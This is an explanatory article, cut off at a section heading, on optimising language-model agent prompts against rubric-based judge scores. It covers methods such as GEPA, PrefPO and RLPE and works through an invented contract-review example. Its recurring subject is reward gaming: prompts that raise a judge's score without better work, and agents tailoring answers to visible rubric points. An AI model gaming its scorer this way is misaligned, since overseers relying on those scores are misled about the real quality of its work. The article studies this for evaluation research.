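# Optimising the prompts of language-model agents against rubrics, and how the reward is gamed

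## Prompts as policies and rubrics as rewards

Prompt optimisation improves a system built on a language model by rewriting the text the model receives, without changing the model itself. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numerical parameters set by training, and on its prompt, which consists of the instructions, examples or stored notes that a developer places before each task. Developers call a model an agent when it can also use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and work through a task in several steps. Many developers can change only an agent's prompt because, as *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) points out, the weights of a deployed agent may be frozen, reachable only through a paid interface or too expensive to update.

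Improving a prompt automatically requires a score that rises when the prompt gets better. For arithmetic or code, a developer can compare the answer with a known one or run a set of tests. A contract review or a piece of medical advice can't be checked this way, so researchers have begun to score such work with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a second language model applies to each output. The score is only as good as the criteria and the model that applies them, and a prompt can score higher without producing better work, which researchers call reward hacking or reward gaming. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward.

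### A fixed model and a prompt make a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available action in each situation. A chess program that opens with the king's pawn in 60 per cent of its games and the queen's pawn in the rest has a policy for the opening position. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in the same terms. The situation is the query plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word), which is then added to the situation. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of the whole response y given task x.

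The same weights produce different probabilities when the prompt changes. In the notation of Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, slightly simplified:

π_p(y|x) = q(y|p, x)

Here q is the agent model, the language model that does the task, with its weights fixed; p is the prompt; and π_p is the prompt policy, the behaviour the model shows under p. Choosing a prompt selects one of the policies the model can display, much as choosing weights selects one of those the network can represent. For an agent, y stands for the whole attempt, including tool calls, and two prompts are comparable only if the tools and the environment stay the same. Wahi gives the example of a change that grants access to files, which is poorly described as "a short textual edit" if its main effect is to expose an answer key. One added line can also change π_p a great deal, while a long addition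 may barely change it.

The idea is older than this notation. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) defined an agent's policy as its memory text together with a choice of model parameters. In their paper on *GEPA*, a method for optimising prompts, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) treated prompts and weights as two sets of learnable parameters in one system, then froze the weights. The meaning of "policy" varies, however. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses it for the model that writes the prompts, which is more clearly called the optimiser model.

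### From rubric to reward

The model that applies the rubric is the judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who used rubrics to train weights, give the usual formula. For each criterion j the judge returns c_j = 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it does not. With w_j as the weight of the criterion, the score is

r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

If the weights are positive, the result lies between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. In the experiments, a language model used a reference answer to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. "Essential" items counted 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. "Pitfall" items counted 0.9 and were worded positively (for example, the response avoids misinformation), so a response earned the points by avoiding the fault.

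Other rubrics give faults a negative weight, and the choice of scoring formula can then affect how policies compare. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and 10 points. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes, its protocol divides the sum of points, penalties included, by the highest positive total available, so a conversation can score below zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead adds points for each fault the output avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a rubric has one merit worth 5 and one fault worth −5. An empty answer scores 0 by the HealthBench rule and 0.5 by the other. On any single task, the two rules rank answers the same way because one score is a shifted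 and rescaled version of the other. Averaged over many tasks with different rubrics, they can rank policies differently.

A developer can also have the judge read the whole rubric and return a single score, instead of using an explicit sum of the scores for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues found that the single score did best overall in their training runs. They judged the explicit sum more controllable and easier to interpret, but sometimes brittle. The explicit sum also shows which criterion failed, which helps when revising prompts.

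A rollout is one complete attempt at a task together with its score. Averaging over rollouts estimates the measured reward of a prompt, Ĵ(p), which is the quantity that the optimisation actually pursues. The task reward, J(p), is how good the work really is. Both are expected values over tasks and outputs:

Ĵ(p) = E[R̂(x, y)]  and  J(p) = E[R(x, y)]

R̂ is the score an output receives from the judge and the software around it (the scoring harness), and R is the score it deserves. Nobody observes R directly. Wahi calls it an idealisation that independent tests or expert reviewers can approximate, with errors of their own. The approximations in use are decent but not excellent. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their training judge against a panel of three leading models from different families, which they treat as a stronger reference but not as ground truth. The panel's members scored about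 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, against human graders.

### An invented example: ten contracts

This example is invented, and its figures only illustrate the arithmetic. A company uses an agent to review supplier contracts. Ten test contracts each contain one clause that breaks company policy, and the first prompt simply asks the agent to review the contract and report any problem. The judge marks each review on three criteria.

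| Criterion | Weight | Contracts that meet it | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the violating clause | 5 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Names the rule breached | 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Gives an acceptable reason | 2 | 2 of 10 | 0.04 |
| Total | 10 | | 0.52 |

Each contribution is the criterion's share of the total weight times the share of contracts that meet it, so the contribution in the first line is 5/10 × 6/10. The measured reward of the first prompt is 0.52. The task reward is the value the company's lawyers would place on the ten reviews, which is not in the table.

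*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a practitioner's field report on running prompt optimisation in production, describes real compliance suites of this shape, in which human reviewers had decided whether a clause broke the rules, marked the offending text and written down why. The agent's output earned a separate pass or fail for its decision, its marked text and its reasons. Software checked the marked text by token overlap, and a judge checked whether the agent's reasons meant the same as the reviewers'. The ten suites in the report had between 9 and 100 cases each, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case. In the invented example, one contract is worth up to 0.10, so a new prompt that scores 0.56 may be no better than the old one.

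### Other ways of raising the same score

Weight training uses the rubric score to adjust the model's parameters, usually by RL, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, sampled 16 responses to each question, had a judge score them, and used the scores to update a model with seven billion parameters. The resulting weights are hard to interpret by inspection. Much of the evidence on rubric gaming comes from experiments of this type, and applying it to prompts is an inference.

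Best-of-n selection draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score, leaving the weights and the prompt unchanged. The contract agent might write eight reviews of each contract and return the one the judge scores highest. Selection can only return something the prompt policy already produces occasionally, and the company pays for eight reviews of every contract.

Refinement within a conversation resembles prompt optimisation because a model reads criticism and text is revised, but the revised text is the answer, not the prompt. Once the agent has corrected its review of one contract, it starts the next contract with the same prompt as before. The method of Shinn and colleagues is a borderline case, because their agent wrote reflections on its failures, kept the last few in memory and tried the same task again. The procedure in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* is clearly prompt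 optimisation. A learner reads the record of a training task and proposes a general rule, which the researchers freeze and test on new tasks.

A misleading instruction in a shared prompt does more harm than a misleading explanation in one conversation because it affects every later answer of its kind. However, as Wahi notes, a team can read a prompt, compare its versions and restore an old one. Prompt revision can also be combined with weight training. *P^2O* (2026) describes a system that alternates between the two, using prompt templates for the hard examples on which ordinary rollouts give little learning signal.

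### What counts as reward gaming

Reward gaming means raising the measured reward through its errors rather than by doing the task better. When both rewards share a scale, Wahi defines the gap between them as g(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p). The gain from replacing prompt p with prompt p′ then splits into two parts:

Ĵ(p′) − Ĵ(p) = [J(p′) − J(p)] + [g(p′) − g(p)]

The first bracket is the improvement in the work. The second is the growth in overscoring, which counts as gaming when the new prompt causes it by producing more of what the scoring gets wrong. One revision can both improve the work and game the scoring. If the contract agent's score rose from 0.52 to 0.64 while the real quality of its reviews rose by 0.04, two thirds of the gain would be spurious. Gaming in this sense does not require intent, since an optimiser model that keeps whatever scores well can end up with a gamed prompt without having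 any representation of the judge's weakness.

When is gaming possible in the first place? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal answer. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

J(π) < J(π′)  and  Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

In words, the two rewards rank two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A reward for the attic and the bedroom only is incomplete but harmless, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. Roughly, leaving things out is safe as long as they matter less in total than any single thing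 included, and few rubrics for open-ended work could meet that standard.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies includes every slight adjustment of some policy's probabilities, a measured reward is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the task reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a finite set of policies, some less trivial unhackable reward always exists, subject to a small technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, so the first theorem does not directly apply to them, but the existence of some unhackable reward is no reason to think that a particular hand-written rubric is one. A hackable rubric may also never be hacked in practice, because the reversed pair may include a policy that no search would ever find, and Skalse and colleagues themselves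 call their definition arguably too strict. A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), considers only measured rewards that correlate with the task reward to begin with. Under this definition, hacking occurs when the policy that is best by the measured reward does worse at the task than a reference policy. For the contract agent, the natural reference is the first prompt.

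Ordinary error differs from gaming. If the agent misreads a clause and loses the points, measured reward and task reward both fall. Judges also make mistakes before any optimisation. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, mark medical answers from a model that had not yet undergone their rubric training. In 10.3 per cent of its judgements it gave credit that the panel's majority would have refused, and in 6.8 per cent it refused credit that the majority would have given. Such mistakes contribute to gaming only when a revision makes the ones in the agent's favour more frequent.

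An optimiser cannot exploit an error that is the same for every prompt. If a judge adds 0.1 to the score of every review, the first prompt rises from 0.52 to 0.62, but every competing prompt rises by the same amount, so the ranking and the course of the search do not change. The error can do harm only if someone treats the score as an absolute grade, for instance by releasing any agent that scores above 0.6.

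Overoptimisation is narrower than gaming. It occurs when measured reward rises and task reward falls from one step of the search to the next. Gaming can also leave task reward unchanged or be present in the first prompt, and neither case would show up as a fall. The best-known demonstration of overoptimisation, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, used reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises the result: optimising against such a model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted "gold" model. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar turn with rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward on medical questions, performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward was at or near its highest at the end. Both results come from training neural networks.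 For prompts, Wahi describes production cases of exploitation and, separately, of lost capability, but gives no measured curve on which one turns into the other.

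## How a prompt is revised from rubric feedback

A score of 0.52 shows that the contract prompt does mediocre work, but gives little idea of what to change. Prompt optimisers differ mainly in how much information about what to change they collect from each rollout. GEPA, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, collects a lot, and researchers often compare later optimisers with it. The published experiments with GEPA and similar methods provide direct evidence about prompts, but most used software or known solutions to score answers, and only a few used a judge with a rubric.

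### One round of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, needs an agent with a simple starting prompt, a set of training cases and a limit on the number of rollouts. Each case contains a task and whatever is needed to score the agent's attempt, such as a reference answer, a rubric or a set of tests.

1. Split the training cases into a feedback set, which supplies material for revisions, and a selection set, which serves only to rank prompts.
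2. Choose a parent prompt from the pool (at first the pool holds only the starting prompt) and run it on a small batch of feedback cases. The batch had three cases in the published runs.
3. Score each attempt and collect text about what went wrong, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items.
4. Give the optimiser model the current prompt, the record of the attempts, the scores and the comments. It diagnoses the failures and writes a new version of the prompt.
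5. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it unless the average score improves.
6. Add a successful revision to the pool and score it on every case in the selection set.
7. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

The text collected in step 3 often exists already. For example, a program that marks code produces an error message before it returns a score of zero, but most training methods discard the message and keep only the score. In the experiments, the feedback on multi-step search questions named the documents that the agent still had to retrieve. For a test of instruction-following, it listed which constraints the answer had met and which it had failed, much as a rubric would. On a privacy task, the feedback was only two scores, one for the quality of the response and one for leaked personal information. Agrawal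 and colleagues add that human graders' explanations could serve the same purpose.

In step 4, the optimiser model receives a standing instruction to read the attempts and the feedback, then write into the new prompt any specialised facts the agent may not have next time and any strategy that seems to generalise. The instruction does not require the model to separate what the task requires from what the scoring happens to reward.

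The small batch in step 5 saves money because a revision that fails there uses only six rollouts, three for the parent and three for the new version. On the search questions, the selection set had 300 cases, so a revision that passed used 300 more. Even with this filter, most of GEPA's rollouts went on the selection set. A gain on three cases is weak evidence of improvement, and a place in the pool only makes a prompt eligible to become a parent. The optimiser model never reads the selection cases, but their scores determine which prompts it revises and which one wins, so the final prompt may do better on those cases than on new ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore reported results on a separate test set.

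Many agents contain several prompts, for instance one for writing search queries and another for summarising documents. GEPA revises one prompt per round, taking them in turn. An optional step called Merge looks for two versions of the agent that descend from the same ancestor but have improvements in different prompts, and combines the better version of each prompt. Merge helped one of the two models in the experiments and lowered the average score of the other.

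### An honest revision of the contract prompt

Suppose the company in the invented example keeps its ten contracts as the selection set and uses other old contracts for feedback. The loop draws three of the feedback contracts. Under the first prompt, the agent earns 0.8 on one contract because it finds the violating clause and names the rule but gives no acceptable reason. It finds nothing in the other two and scores 0 on each, so the batch averages 0.27. According to the judge's comments, both missed clauses are in schedules attached after the signatures. The agent opened only the main agreement, according to the record of tool calls.

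The optimiser model adds two sentences to the prompt. The first tells the agent to read every schedule and annex, and the second tells it to check each obligation against the list of company rules and name any rule it breaks. On the same batch, the agent now finds one of the two clauses it had missed and names the rule that clause breaks. The average score rises to 0.53, the revised prompt enters the pool, and the loop runs it on the ten selection contracts.

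| Criterion | Weight | First prompt | Revised prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the violating clause | 5 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.05 |
| Names the rule breached | 3 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.03 |
| Gives an acceptable reason | 2 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0.52 | 0.60 | +0.08 |

This revision raises the task reward along with the measured reward, because the agent now reads pages it used to skip and the company's lawyers would value the extra finding. But the whole gain comes from one contract, and rerunning the unchanged prompt might produce a gain as large. The company could be more confident in the improvement if the agent found the seventh clause on several reruns. The reasons now account for the most unearned points. They are still missing or unacceptable in eight reviews, and correcting them could add 0.16 to the score. Finding the remaining clauses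 could add 0.15.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a loop of this kind in *Autorubric*. Their agent, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers, and a judge model marked the reviews on ten yes-or-no criteria. The agent scored 0.47 with a vague one-line instruction. The loop then passed the failed criteria to an optimiser model, which wrote fuller instructions, and the score rose to 0.85 after a single revision. Instructions written by an expert scored 0.82, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the revision beat the expert's version. When a different model graded a fresh set of reviews, the revision raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's version scored 0.78. The size of the improvement over the one-line instruction therefore depended heavily on the judge.

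### Choosing a parent prompt

A simple method is to keep revising whichever prompt has the best average score. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) describes such a loop for tutoring prompts. A model looks for weak dimensions in the rubric scores and proposes edits, a benchmark run scores the result, and the loop keeps the edit or reverts it. This method can get stuck. In one run by Agrawal and colleagues, a search of this type found one good new strategy and then used up its budget on failed attempts to refine it.

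GEPA instead samples its parents from the prompts that score best on at least one selection case. An invented table with four prompts illustrates this.

| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.600 | 2/5 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.575 | 2/5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.325 | 1/5 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.525 | 0 |

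Prompt B leads on case 1, A leads on case 3 and C leads on case 4, while A, B and D tie for the lead on case 2. GEPA then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. It removes D because A matches D on three cases and beats it on case 3. The remaining prompts form a Pareto frontier. A and B each lead or tie on two cases and C leads on one, so their chances of being selected are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

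A search that always revised the prompt with the best average score would never revise C, although C is the only prompt that handles case 4. C may contain an instruction that the others lack, and a descendant of C might keep that instruction while fixing the rest. But the rule can also keep a poor prompt among the parents because of a single lucky attempt, since the published algorithm gives each prompt only one score per selection case.

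Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Sampling from the frontier raised the average score by about 12 points over the starting prompts. Always revising the best prompt raised it by about 6 points, and keeping a pool of the best four raised it by about 5. On the instruction-following benchmark, always revising the best prompt led to a lower score than the starting prompt's. They tested only one model, with one budget for each benchmark, but the difference is large.

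### What other optimisers learn from

Early optimisers used only scores. APE, from 2022, had a language model write many candidate instructions and kept the ones that scored highest. OPRO, from 2023, gave the model a history of earlier prompts with their scores and asked it for a better one. Neither method gave the model the reasons an answer had lost points. For the contract agent, such a method would have to keep rewording the request for a review until one version happened to mention schedules.

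The next methods revised prompts using written criticism. In ProTeGi (2023), a language model examines failed cases, writes down what was wrong with the prompt and edits it to correct the fault. The paper calls these criticisms textual gradients, by analogy with the gradients that guide weight training, although the method computes no derivatives. TextGrad (2024) extended the idea to systems with several steps by passing criticism back from the final output to the earlier steps. GEPA also uses written criticism, and adds the text that the scoring software produces while computing a score and the frontier of parent prompts.

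MIPROv2 (2024) searches over instructions and worked examples together. It runs the system on training cases, keeps successful attempts as possible examples, and has a language model propose instructions. In the configuration that Agrawal and colleagues used for comparison, it prepared 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of examples. It then uses a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well, tries some of them, and updates the model using only their scores.

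Some newer optimisers ask the judge for a comparison instead of a score, on the theory that a judge can more reliably tell which of two outputs is better than put a number on either. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, treat prompts as players in a tournament. The judge compares the outputs of two prompts on the same inputs, and a prompt's rank depends on how many opponents it beats more than half the time. A full tournament between 50 prompts would need 1,225 pairings, each repeated over many inputs, so the method has to choose its duels. For every pair i and j it represents the unknown chance θ_ij that i beats j by a probability distribution

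θ_ij ~ Beta(W_ij + 1, W_ji + 1)

where W_ij counts the duels that i has won against j. After three wins and one loss the distribution is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67 and a wide spread. The method draws random values from these distributions to pick a prompt that could still be the champion, then picks an opponent against which the result is still uncertain. From time to time it has a language model write a variant of the current leader.

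The method needs no reference answers, but it depends on a judge that can recognise the better output. In a test on 20 prompts of known accuracy, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round when the judge was perfect. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it came close on two reasoning tasks, but on a task about geometric shapes its top-ranked prompt stayed between sixth and eighth in actual accuracy. When the two answers differed on that task, Llama's choices were only slightly better than chance. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose much more accurately.

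*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) combines comparisons with written criticism. Its loop samples two prompts from a pool and shows a judge model the outputs of both, along with criteria in plain language. The judge picks the better set of outputs and explains why. An optimiser model then rewrites the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool without having to pass a test; selection takes place at the end. The quality of the rewriting mattered more than the quality of the comparison, at least in this loop. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 as the optimiser raised the result on an instruction-following benchmark by 11.5 per cent, while the same replacement for the judge raised it by 6.1 per cent.

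Other systems leave the main instructions alone and accumulate notes. The reflections of Shinn and colleagues are an early example, and Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) keeps a growing memory of strategies while the model is in use. Anthropic's product announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that record what they learn as they work. A process called dreaming then reorganises the notes between sessions and pools lessons from several agents. Such notes also change the prompt policy, but there may be no fixed point at which someone compares the new policy with the old one.

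The most recent variant trains the optimiser model itself. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used RL to train a nine-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model, whose weights stayed fixed. The trained model reads ten attempts, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt. Its reward is the other model's accuracy with that prompt on the same ten questions. Training took 12,800 trial prompts for each benchmark. On two of three benchmarks, the resulting prompts beat those of GEPA and TextGrad, although both ran on the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. On the third, a planning test, the two older methods did somewhat better. All the rewards came from software that checked answers. It is an open question whether a model trained against a rubric judge would learn to write better prompts or learn the judge's weaknesses.

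### Agents that act over many steps

When a prompt is used to answer questions, the model produces one output per case, and any fault is usually visible in that output. An agent may take dozens of actions before it is scored, and the action that caused a failure may come long before the end. If the agent consists of several models, the optimiser also has to work out which of their prompts to change. GEPA revises the prompts in turn and relies on the optimiser model to find the relevant part of the record of the attempt.

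In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) use one model to diagnose an agent's problems and another to rewrite its prompts. Their method, RAPOA, improves an agent that moves through a small grid world, sees only its surroundings and must carry out missions such as placing one object next to another. The agent uses one model to describe the scene and another to choose actions, each with its own prompt. After a set of episodes, a behaviour analyser reads the records and lists problems in order of severity. For each problem, it names the model at fault, gives a reason and suggests a change. It must also look for successful behaviour to reinforce, and it may abstain if the episodes suggest no changes. Another model, the mutator, then rewrites the relevant prompt.

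To be accepted, the candidate must beat the current prompts by more than a threshold δ, first on the missions of the current cycle and then on a fixed set of 20 others. If it fails, the mutator moves on to the next problem on the list. The stricter version of the first stage uses all 20 missions of the cycle, while the looser version uses only those that prompted the criticism. Each cycle can use new missions because the game generates them at random. A company with only ten marked contracts can't draw new examples each cycle.

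When Fernandes and colleagues removed the test and accepted every revision, the search still found good prompts, but later revisions undid the gains. The analyser and the mutator are normally given a record of which earlier proposals passed and which failed. With every proposal marked as accepted, that record no longer distinguished helpful changes from harmful ones. A high threshold δ, however, blocked useful revisions on the hardest type of mission, where successes were rare. On the other types, no setting was clearly best.

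The best configuration that began with detailed instructions raised the share of successful episodes from 65.5 to 79.2 per cent across five types of mission. Almost all of this gain came from the hardest type, where success rose from 8.3 to 72.5 per cent. With sparse starting instructions, the same kind of agent improved by only about two points. The experiments cover one game suite and one language model. A more important limitation for rubrics is that the reward depended on mission completion, which the game can verify. A behaviour analyser that worked from a judge's comments would carry over the judge's mistakes.

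### Where the rubric sits

The judge must have the rubric in order to apply it. A developer can also show it to the optimiser model or put it in the agent's own prompt, and the choice determines how much the parties whose work earns the score know about the scoring. (The rubric can itself be the object of revision, as in *RubricWorld* (2026), but the loops described so far hold it fixed.)

If only the judge has the rubric, the other models get information about it indirectly. PrefPO comes close to this arrangement. Its optimiser model receives the losing prompt and the judge's feedback but not the criteria, although a different model sees the criteria when it writes a variant to start the pool. The feedback still reveals part of the rubric. For example, a comment that a contract review names no rule shows that naming the rule counts, and after enough rounds the optimiser model could reconstruct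 most of a short rubric. Passing on only scores reveals less, but the loop can still produce a gamed prompt.

When feedback to the optimiser model includes the rubric items, as with GEPA's feedback on constraints or the failed criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch, the model can address each fault directly. The feedback also reveals the exact wording of the criteria, and sometimes their weights. The optimiser can copy all this into the prompt, which gives the agent a version of the rubric that nobody decided to show it. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that their revised instructions are closely tied to the rubric and the model that produced them, and that another rubric might reward different trade-offs. Some reviews still had poor factual grounding after their revision.

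In the third arrangement, the developer gives the agent the criteria. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a service in which the developer writes a rubric, the agent works towards it, and a separate grader reports which criteria the result passed or failed so that the agent can try again. This refines the result within a conversation but does not optimise the prompt. *EvoRubrics* (2026) has a trained model write a rubric for each medical question and places it in the prompt of the model that answers. The prompt template shows positive and negative points and explains that larger values suggest stronger emphasis. It also warns that the rubric may be incomplete or wrong, and tells the model to draft its normal answer first and not to let the rubric override sound medical reasoning. Even with these sensible warnings, a model that can see the points may still tailor its answer to earn them.

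Developers can also restrict the information given to the judge, though this does not limit the information the agent has about the rubric. Singhal and colleagues hide both prompts from their judge so that it assesses the prompts' outputs rather than their stated aims. The grader in Anthropic's service works in its own context window and has no access to the agent's reasoning.

There is a good case for telling the agent the criteria, since many of them are requirements of the job. An agent that must name the breached rule should be told so, as it is in the honest revision of the contract prompt. If given the full rubric, the contract agent would also learn that finding the clause is worth five points and giving a reason is worth two, and it could work out which qualities of a good review earn no points.

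## Why prompt revision needs few trials, and when it fails

Training a model's weights on a new task by RL typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts, whereas revising an agent's prompt with GEPA often improves the agent within a few hundred. There are four reasons to expect this. Written feedback carries more information than a single score, and a language model already has much of the knowledge needed to act on that feedback. One new sentence in a prompt can change the agent's behaviour on every later task, and the change takes effect at once because no weights need updating.

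Each of these premises fails for some tasks. A method can also learn quickly but be limited in how much it can learn, so Wahi treats sample efficiency, feedback quality and the range of behaviour the method can produce as separate explanations to test. Most of the evidence is directly about prompts, but software rather than a judge with a rubric did nearly all of the scoring.

### GEPA against weight training

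Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that samples a group of answers to the same question and adjusts the weights to make the better-than-average ones more probable. *AffToM* (2026), which used GRPO with partly rubric-based rewards to train a model on questions about videos, gives the formula. An answer with reward r_i receives the advantage

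A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s + δ)

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when the rewards barely differ. Suppose four reviews of one contract score 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The best review has an advantage of about 1.4, and the same value applies to every token in it, including the tokens that contributed nothing to the score. The useful ones stand out only over many groups.

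In the main comparison, both methods started from the same agents, built on Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require searching several documents, IFBench tests instruction-following, PUPA tests privacy, and the other two benchmarks are sets of mathematics problems. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
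| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA finished about 6 points above GRPO on average and 19 points above it on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues first reported these leads as 6 and 20 per cent, then restated them in percentage points. They also claim that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, a figure that comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. But GRPO scored lower on IFBench than the untrained agent, so a method that used no rollouts would also have beaten it, and GEPA's own gain was under two points. When full budgets are compared, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts.

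GEPA matched GRPO's best score on the validation questions after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the benchmark. It used most of these only to rank prompts. Counting only the rollouts that supplied feedback, GEPA reached its best prompt after 79 to 737.

GRPO might have improved with more than 24,000 rollouts, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands. The main runs also trained only a small set of added parameters, although training all the weights gave a similar result. GRPO won on AIME-2025, but its lead was only about two of the test's 30 problems.

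The comparison on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, covered only prompt optimisers. GEPA raised the average score by 12.2 points, TextGrad by 6.1 and MIPROv2 by 5.6.

### What written feedback adds

In the contract example, a review that scores 0.5 may have found the violating clause and earned no other credit, or it may have named the rule and given an acceptable reason without marking the clause. An optimiser that receives only the score can't distinguish these cases. A comment from the judge identifies which one occurred after a single rollout.

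GEPA's lead over MIPROv2, which learns only from scores, fits this premise, but the two methods differ in many other ways. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, ran a more controlled test that kept one search method, modelled on GEPA, and varied mainly what the optimiser model read. Qwen3.5 9B was both agent and optimiser. In each round, the agent used the current prompt to answer 20 training questions, and the optimiser wrote five revisions of the prompt, each after reading three of the answers.

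Revisions based only on failed answers gained the most, an average of 8.0 points over five benchmarks. Revisions made without reading any answers gained only 1.4 points, but they also skipped the usual trial on three questions. When Zhou and Cheng restored the trial, these revisions gained 4.5 points, slightly more than the 3.7 points from revisions based on a random mix of answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying several rewrites and keeping the best, and reading answers clearly helped only when the optimiser read the right ones.

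Even the advantage of reading failures comes mostly from one benchmark, LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0 to 67.7 per cent. The average gain on the other four was 1.5 points. Each result also comes from a single search, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Written feedback matters most when it contains facts that the model can't work out. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) gives an example from Banking77, a test in which a model sorts bank customers' questions into categories. The category names appeared only in the error messages. One optimiser spent its early revisions on formatting and scored 0.372, while GEPA, in which the optimiser model is always instructed to copy such facts into the prompt, scored 0.664.

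### How much depends on the optimiser model

The optimiser model may have the relevant information and still write a poor prompt. Singhal and colleagues showed this with RLPE, which trains a model to write prompts. Given the same kind of evidence about a set of puzzles, the model wrote prompts that raised accuracy by 5.5 points before training and 16.8 points after. When several models revised the same ten prompts for these puzzles, the trained model added 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. The trained model had practised on that benchmark, so part of its lead may come from learning the benchmark's peculiarities rather than from general skill.

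On a planning benchmark, Claude Opus 5 wrote each prompt after reading only ten attempts, without any search. These prompts raised accuracy from about 5 to 58 per cent on average. GEPA reached 51 per cent with its largest standard budget, GPT-5.6 Sol as its optimiser model and a validation set for selecting prompts. Further rounds in which each model criticised and revised its own prompts added no more than 3 points on any benchmark, except for the untrained small model, whose planning prompts had been weak.

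The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger optimiser model speeds up the search. *Lineage Is Memory* found no clear gain from replacing GPT-4.1 Mini with GPT-4.1 on three tasks that depended on feedback. Letting each revision build on an earlier one, instead of always restarting from the original prompt, raised the score by 0.380. In *RSI-Env* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and another strong model were not consistently better at improving a weaker agent than the weaker model itself. On one set of command-line tasks, the agent reached 18.0 per cent under its own guidance and 6.7 per cent under Astra's. These experiments also allowed changes to the agent's software and weights, and in the settings with recorded times, Astra used less than seven of the 30 hours available. They are weak evidence about prompts alone, but they are a reason not to assume that the strongest available model makes the best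 optimiser.

### What one prompt can and can't change

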